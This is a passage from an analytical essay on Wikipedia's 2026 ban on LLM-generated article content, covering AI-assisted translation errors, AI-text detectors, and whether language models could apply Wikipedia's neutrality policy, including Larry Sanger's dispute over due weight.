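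On March 20, 2026, editors replaced it with a broader rule, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models says that such text often violates the core content policies and that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". LLM stands for large language model. The guideline makes two exceptions:

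- Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and use some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under a separate guideline.

The first exception originally allowed "refinements". Within a week, editors narrowed this to "basic copyedits", the wording that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes.

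The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, says only that more than 40 editors took part. German Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Much of the case for the ban was about workload. Administrators were receiving more and more reports about AI text. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a person using a chatbot. Some supporters also valued human authorship for its own sake, a reason that would still apply if models became more accurate.

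The obvious alternative to a ban was to let people use models as long as they checked the output. The Slop quotes an editor, NicheSports, who wrote that "almost no one" reviews such text well enough, "but most think that they do". Wiki Education's experience supports this, since the flagged student articles looked fine until staff opened the sources.

An opponent, GreenLipstickLesbian, argued that the ban gives people a reason to lie about using AI. That is a serious objection, because disclosure tells reviewers which text to check first. The ban also excludes good text, such as articles from a system like WikiCrow, whose statements about genes had better citations than Wikipedia's. Supporters can reply that if good AI text were exempt, volunteers would again have to check every claim to find out whether the exemption applied.

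### What the ban allows a checker to do

The guideline limits automatic correction much more than automatic flagging. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rule but is not binding, says that basic copyediting means fixing errors such as those in spelling, punctuation and capitalization, and can include cutting a redundant word or splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting, and editors may not use a model for that.

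By that standard, most of the GPT-4 rewrites that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested would probably break the rule, since the model added hedges and changed the meaning of some sentences. The exception also covers only an editor's own writing, so a tool that neutralized other people's sentences would fall outside it. Tone Check avoids the problem because the editor writes the new wording.

According to the information page, editors may still use models to find faults, such as repetition or a summary box that contradicts the article, as long as they evaluate the suggestions themselves. Alaexis's citation checker fits this description.

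### Enforcing a rule about authorship

Under the ban, editors can ask where a text came from instead of asking several harder questions about it. This helps when they know the answer. According to the information page, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote a text can act without finding a particular false or biased sentence. Such certainty isn't rare, because some people admit to using AI when asked. Anyone who wants to keep the text has to show that it complies, and other editors may well dispute that.

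Editors can nominate the article for deletion through the ordinary discussion, or move it out of the encyclopedia into draft space if someone is likely to fix it. They seldom use the fast deletion route from August 2025, because its criteria are technical and rarely apply.

When it is unclear whether AI wrote a text, the guideline requires more than "stylistic or linguistic signs" before anyone imposes sanctions, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. It advises checking whether the text complies with the core content policies and looking at the editor's recent edits. A reviewer who suspects AI therefore has to open the sources and compare them with the claims, much as before the ban.

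The caution about style is justified. *TSM-Bench* tested 12 detectors on tasks editors use models for, such as continuing a paragraph, summarizing an article or neutralizing a sentence. Models doing these tasks have human text to work from, so their output looks more human than an article written from only a title. Compared with tests on generic AI text, accuracy fell by up to 32 percent for detectors that need no training examples, 20 percent for ready-made ones and 10 percent for those trained on the task.

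Detectors trained on generic text had learned superficial patterns in the models' writing and did badly on the realistic tasks. Training on the realistic tasks produced detectors that also worked on generic text, so better training data would help. The benchmark didn't include Pangram, the detector Wiki Education uses, which may do better.

Automatic enforcement is likely to catch careless editors first. Paste Check, which reached all Wikipedias in early March 2026, prompts newcomers about pasted text that they probably didn't write and tags the edit for possible review. It is meant to prevent copyright violations, but it could also flag a pasted chatbot answer. Someone who retypes the answer, or has an AI agent make the edit directly, would avoid the check.

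There appears to be no published count of how much AI text the ban has removed or deterred. Even a fall in reports of AI text would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that people had stopped using models or had become better at hiding their use. Having volunteers check every citation in a random sample of new edits would be more informative, because it would measure what the core policies are meant to protect, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

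### AI-assisted translation

Translation is the largest task the ban leaves open to models. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation sets four conditions for putting the result into an English article:

1. The editor knows both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate.
2. The editor has removed any invented material and other violations of the core policies.
3. The editor has checked the original article's sources, the translation reflects them fairly, and every claim that someone is likely to challenge has an inline citation.
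4. The editor has followed the usual rules for translations, including crediting the original.

Editors can keep a raw translation in their own user space or in draft space, but they must tag it immediately as needing review.

The third condition goes beyond translation, since even an accurate English version of a badly sourced French article would fail it. Meeting it therefore takes a lot of work, because the translator has to find and read sources that somebody else chose.

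404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes errors in Wikipedia articles translated quickly with the help of language models. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays translators to produce the articles. A draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but when Lebleu checked the page, it didn't mention the family. Other translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and the one on the 1879 French Senate election cited unrelated sources for some paragraphs.

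Lebleu found some of these errors by checking the first few translations on a list, so those errors weren't chosen for being the worst. But the sample was too small to give a reliable error rate.

The organization advertised the job at $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. A translator who produced 20 articles in 40 hours would have only two hours to translate each one and check its sources. Jonathan Zimmermann, the organization's president, told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota and that translators were paid by the hour. He also said that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent.

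Wikipedia's editors decided to block individual translators rather than ban the project. A translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked after one more example. Editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each article, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. These rules depend on whether the sources support the text, so editors don't have to prove which words came from a model.

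The Open Knowledge Association responded by adding an automatic check. Translators must now give the finished draft and the original to a second model, which looks for omissions, discrepancies and mistakes. Zimmermann called the early findings highly effective, without giving figures, and said the check would supplement human review rather than replace it.

A model can check a translation against the original article more easily than it can check an ordinary citation. It has the full text of both articles, so paywalls and missing books don't prevent the comparison, and it can look for sentences or references that appear in only one of them. That should catch swapped sources and added paragraphs. But if the original article cites the wrong page of a book, the translation will match it and pass, so someone still has to check the book.

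## Whether written rules can replace editors' judgement

Wikipedia's own tools flag problems and leave the decision to a person, though this may only be a stopgap until models improve. One argument is that no model could take over the decision, because the written policies leave out much of what editors use to make it. Some disputes do need a discussion among editors, but the gaps in the policies don't mean that a model must apply them worse than a single editor would.

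### The argument against full automation

The argument has three premises:

1. Neutrality on Wikipedia comes out of a process among editors.
2. Written rules don't settle how they apply to a particular case.
3. A model that has only the rules will therefore reach different decisions from the community.

If all three are true, full automation would replace Wikipedia's neutrality with something else, even if the model never misread a rule.

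In *Is the Wikipedia Neutral?*, Reagle (2005) wrote that Wikipedia's culture treats neutrality more as a process than as an end result. Editors should explain each other's views as sympathetically as they can, a practice they call "writing for the enemy". Reagle defines a neutral claim as one that satisfies the parties to a dispute, or at least leaves them all dissatisfied. A program can't tell from the text alone whether a claim meets this definition, because that depends on how people respond.

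The second premise draws on Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which Ashkinaze and colleagues apply to Wikipedia. Suchman distinguished plans, procedures worked out in advance from general principles, from situated actions, which respond to the circumstances. She argued that AI systems execute plans, while people act in situations. In Wikipedia's case, the policy is the plan, and an editor's decision about one sentence is the situated action. For example, the policy requires proportionate coverage but doesn't say how many sentences the article on evolution should give to creationist objections. In *Good Faith Collaboration*, Reagle uses that article to show that editors who accept the policy can still disagree about proportion.

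More detailed rules might not help. Matei and Dobrescu (2011), in *Wikipedia's "Neutral Point of View"*, studied the encyclopedia's founding documents and concluded that ambiguity is central to how it makes policy. If so, some editors may agree on the policy only because they can interpret it differently.

Swarts's 2009 study of the article "Clean coal technology" illustrates how much work can go into applying the rules. Over three years, the article contained 39 distinct facts, and editors produced 142 different rewrites, an average of between three and four per fact. But editors also rewrite text to update it or fix clumsy prose, so the count doesn't show how many of the changes concerned neutrality. It also doesn't rule out that a model with the same sources could have written an acceptable version sooner.

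### A process can produce bias

The first premise is hard to reconcile with the policy. *Mind Your POV* (2018) quotes a passage that calls the policy "non-negotiable" and bars editors from overriding its principles by consensus. Under that wording, an article could violate the policy even if every editor agreed on it.

Something like this seems to have happened on Croatian Wikipedia. Bayer and Bri quote the abstract of a 2025 article by Car and Šobota, which describes how right-wing administrators used the neutrality and verifiability policies to suppress dissent and enforce a single ideological position.

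A weaker version of the premise still holds, that discussion among people with different views is the best available way to work out what the policy requires in a disputed case. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes one such dispute. In November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said on CNN that the article "Gaza genocide" fell short of the encyclopedia's standards of neutrality. Its opening described the genocide as a fact. Wales wanted it to say that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Other editors, who had spent a long time weighing the evidence, objected, and one told Wales to "show your homework".

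Both sides knew the policy well, so rereading it would not have ended the argument. They disagreed about whether the description was still seriously contested, and a model would have to decide that too. Its answer would be of little use to editors unless it came with reasons and sources they could examine.

### How often experienced editors agree

The third premise compares a model with "the community", but experienced editors often disagree with one another. For *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia by Leveraging Patterns in Editing Behaviors*, Asthana et al. (2021) recruited nine English Wikipedia editors who averaged about ten years' experience. They compared the text before and after each edit and decided whether the change concerned citations, point of view, clarification or none of these. At least three editors labelled each of 434 edits.

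| Purpose of the edit | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| Citations | 0.59 |
| Clarification | 0.17 |
| Point of view | 0.02 |

Agreement on point of view was barely above chance, so knowing one editor's answer gave almost no indication of another's.

For about 40 of the edits, the editor had given neutrality as the reason in a comment that the participants couldn't see. In about 30 percent of these cases, no participant recognized neutrality as the purpose. The percentage is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that the reason for a neutrality edit often isn't visible in the text.

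The study probably understates how well editors can agree. Participants spent less than half a minute on the average edit and could not discuss it. Three of them said some cases required knowledge of the subject. They were also identifying the purpose of a change, which is a different task from deciding whether a sentence is neutral.

Even so, the result weakens the third premise. In the tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the models' decisions often differed from that of the one editor who changed a sentence, but a second editor might have disagreed with that editor too. A fairer test would compare the models' decisions with the outcomes of discussions.

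The same result supports the weaker version of the first premise. If experienced editors don't reach the same answer when they work separately, much of the agreement in a stable article probably comes from discussion and revision. A panel of models wouldn't provide a ready-made standard either, because the four models in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* also agreed only modestly.

### Giving a model past decisions

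Besides the rules themselves, a model can use the tutorials, examples and answers to common questions that accompany Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Reagle argues in *Good Faith Collaboration* that a wiki narrows the usual gap between an organization's written policy and its practice, since the people who follow the policy can edit it. The written rules therefore already contain some results of earlier disputes.

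Developers could also include past decisions in the prompt. When Ashkinaze and colleagues included ten, accuracy didn't change significantly. But they picked the ten at random from the same broad topic, whereas a lawyer looking for precedents would search for the most similar cases.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested that approach on social media posts:

1. A program retrieved the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one.
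2. A person or a language model decided which of them were true precedents.
3. The decisions in those precedents determined the verdict.

For comparison, other people and the same kind of model judged the posts using written guidelines. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate verdicts from precedents were than verdicts from guidelines, measured against each group's actual decisions or ratings.

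| Task and group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating toxicity: people who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Rating toxicity: people who had been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Keeping or removing comments: Reddit's Coronavirus forum | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Keeping or removing comments: Reddit's Games forum | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Keeping or removing comments: Reddit's AmItheAsshole forum | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

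These are large gains, but people in the first four groups achieved them only when the precedents were binding. When participants read the same cases and then gave their own verdict, they did not do significantly better than people using the guidelines. Only on the AmItheAsshole forum were free verdicts more accurate than those based on guidelines, by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because its moderators tolerate doubtful posts. They didn't test free verdicts by a language model because the full set of precedents wouldn't fit in its prompt, though current models could read far more.

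Precedents don't help every model. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. When the researchers added the five most similar past decisions to the written rules, Jev generally became better at identifying which rule a post had broken. With Laya, the precedents often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

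Both studies dealt with social media, and similar wording is a poor guide to precedent on Wikipedia. A search program may match two sentences that each call a politician a dictator, though reliable sources support the word in only one case. An earlier discussion of the same article would be a better precedent. Suppose the editors of the Port Ellery article agreed last year to leave out the seals until someone published a study linking them to the desalination plant. A model would need the reason as well as the decision, because the decision would lapse once such a study appeared.

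There appears to be no published test in which a model reads talk-page debates before making neutrality decisions, so the third premise is so far well supported only for models given the rules or a handful of examples.

### When the model follows the rule more closely

A model can disagree with an editor and still be right. In the herbal clinic example, the editor's wording strengthened the medical claim, while GPT-4 wrote that the clinic "claims to treat" the conditions in one version and "provides services" for them in another. Ashkinaze and colleagues thought the model had arguably applied the policy more faithfully than the editor. That seems right, although "claims" itself adds some doubt.

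The argument against automation has a gap, because any difference between a model's decisions and the community's counts against the model only where the community has applied its own policy correctly.

### Sanger's case against due weight

Some critics, including Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger, object to the policy itself. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger argues that due weight abandons neutrality. The standard he wrote in January 2002 was that an article should fairly represent every side of a dispute without implying that any side is correct.

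Sanger objects that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so whoever chooses the sources also chooses which views count. He argues that calling a balance "false" means deciding which view is right. By his account, Wikipedia's articles early in the pandemic either left out the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory or called it a conspiracy theory, and scientists later took it seriously. He would generally give competing views equal space and attribute labels such as "pseudoscience" to the people who use them.

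Sanger's best point is the one about sources. But equal space looks more like a new rule than a return to the old one. In the Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026), he acknowledges that early Wikipedia accepted giving less attention to extreme minority views. Reagle's book quotes a message from 2000 in which Sanger promised that Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor, would include views held by "any significant minority of experts", which already made expert support a test for inclusion. In another essay, Sanger concedes that equal space isn't always fair.

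In July 2026, Sanger used a model to support his case. In *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia* (2026), he describes asking Claude Opus 4.8 Max to choose ten "culture war" topics and find the two most clearly biased statements in the opening section of each Wikipedia article. A second prompt produced ten more. Sanger checked the quotations, asked for some corrections, and concluded that Wikipedia should stop calling its policy neutral.

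The exercise is weak evidence of how biased Wikipedia is, because the prompts asked for biased statements, gave no definition of neutrality and covered only the most divisive subjects. Claude did drop five other articles for lack of clear examples, so it could return a negative result. A better test would give the model Wikipedia's definition in one run and Sanger's in another, and would mix in articles from other encyclopedias without naming their origin.

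Some of Claude's objections could persuade an editor under the current policy. Claude objected, for example, that the article on trans-exclusionary radical feminism said the movement "has been linked to" disinformation without saying by whom. Other objections depend on Sanger's standard. Claude objected to calling the Lost Cause, a myth about the Confederacy, pseudohistorical, while conceding that the scholarship behind that label was strong. Under Wikipedia's policy, strong scholarship is a reason to state the conclusion plainly.

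### The reply from the policy's defenders

Defenders say Sanger is asking for a different kind of neutrality. According to an essay in The Signpost, the policy calls for a faithful, proportional summary of the best available sources, not an ideal balance. An article that states what those sources agree on complies with the policy.

Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, by an editor who has contributed for 25 years, argues that due weight improves articles because disputes send people looking for more and better sources. It admits that many moderately controversial articles have glaring gaps in neutrality and verifiability, but attributes them to a lack of attention from skilled editors. *Larry Sanger's Nine Theses on Wikipedia, Ranked* is open to changing the policy's wording, but its main argument is likewise that editors have to put into practice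 the neutrality the policy already requires.

This is a good answer to the claim that due weight is only a cover for bias. It doesn't fully answer the objection about sources, because editors decide which sources are better. The best response to that objection is that people of any political view can check a publication's record of errors and corrections. This supports the principle of preferring better sources, but it doesn't show that every rating editors have made is right.

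Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger on June 22, 2026, but the ban doesn't settle the argument. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main grounds were that he had canvassed his followers on X to support a project he was proposing on Wikipedia and that he was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many editors were also concerned that he had called for people to expose other editors' identities.

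### Differences between language editions

A model can't apply one set of Wikipedia rules everywhere, because each language edition makes its own. Most editions have no list of source ratings, their rules on tone vary, and German Wikipedia adopted its AI ban separately from English Wikipedia. Research that Reagle cites also found that contributors to different editions think differently about power, collectivism and anonymity. These differences could affect who challenges whom in a discussion, even when two editions have similar policies.

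Training a model on each edition's past decisions would avoid imposing English Wikipedia's rules on the others. But a model trained on Croatian Wikipedia while a group of administrators controlled it would have learned to enforce that group's ideology, and might have done so more consistently than they did. The administrators' critics could at least appeal to the written policies. A developer could therefore check output against both the written policies and past decisions, and send the cases where the two checks disagree to editors.

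### Misapplied rules and disputed rules

A model that misapplies a rule needs a different remedy from one that correctly applies a disputed rule. The table compares Wikipedia's policy with Sanger's proposal on five examples.

| Text | Wikipedia's policy | Sanger's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "So-and-so is the greatest", in the article's own voice | Violation | Violation |
| A sourced statement that an advertisement called Barack Obama a hypocrite | Acceptable | Acceptable |
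| "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" | Violation | Acceptable |
| "The flat-Earth theory is false" | Acceptable | Violation |
| Equal space for two views that reliable sources cover 90 to 10 | Violation | Acceptable |

GPT-4 was wrong under both standards when it flagged "hypocrite", and a better model could avoid that error. The right answers in the last three rows depend on which standard the encyclopedia has chosen, so improving the model would not settle them. Someone has to choose the standard before a developer can measure the checker's accuracy.

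In the dispute over the Gaza article, both sides appealed to Wikipedia's own standard but disagreed about what it required. A model could help by collecting the sources and showing where they conflict, so that editors could argue from the same evidence. A test set that includes such cases should record the disagreement, since a single "correct" label would penalize a model for taking a position that many editors hold.
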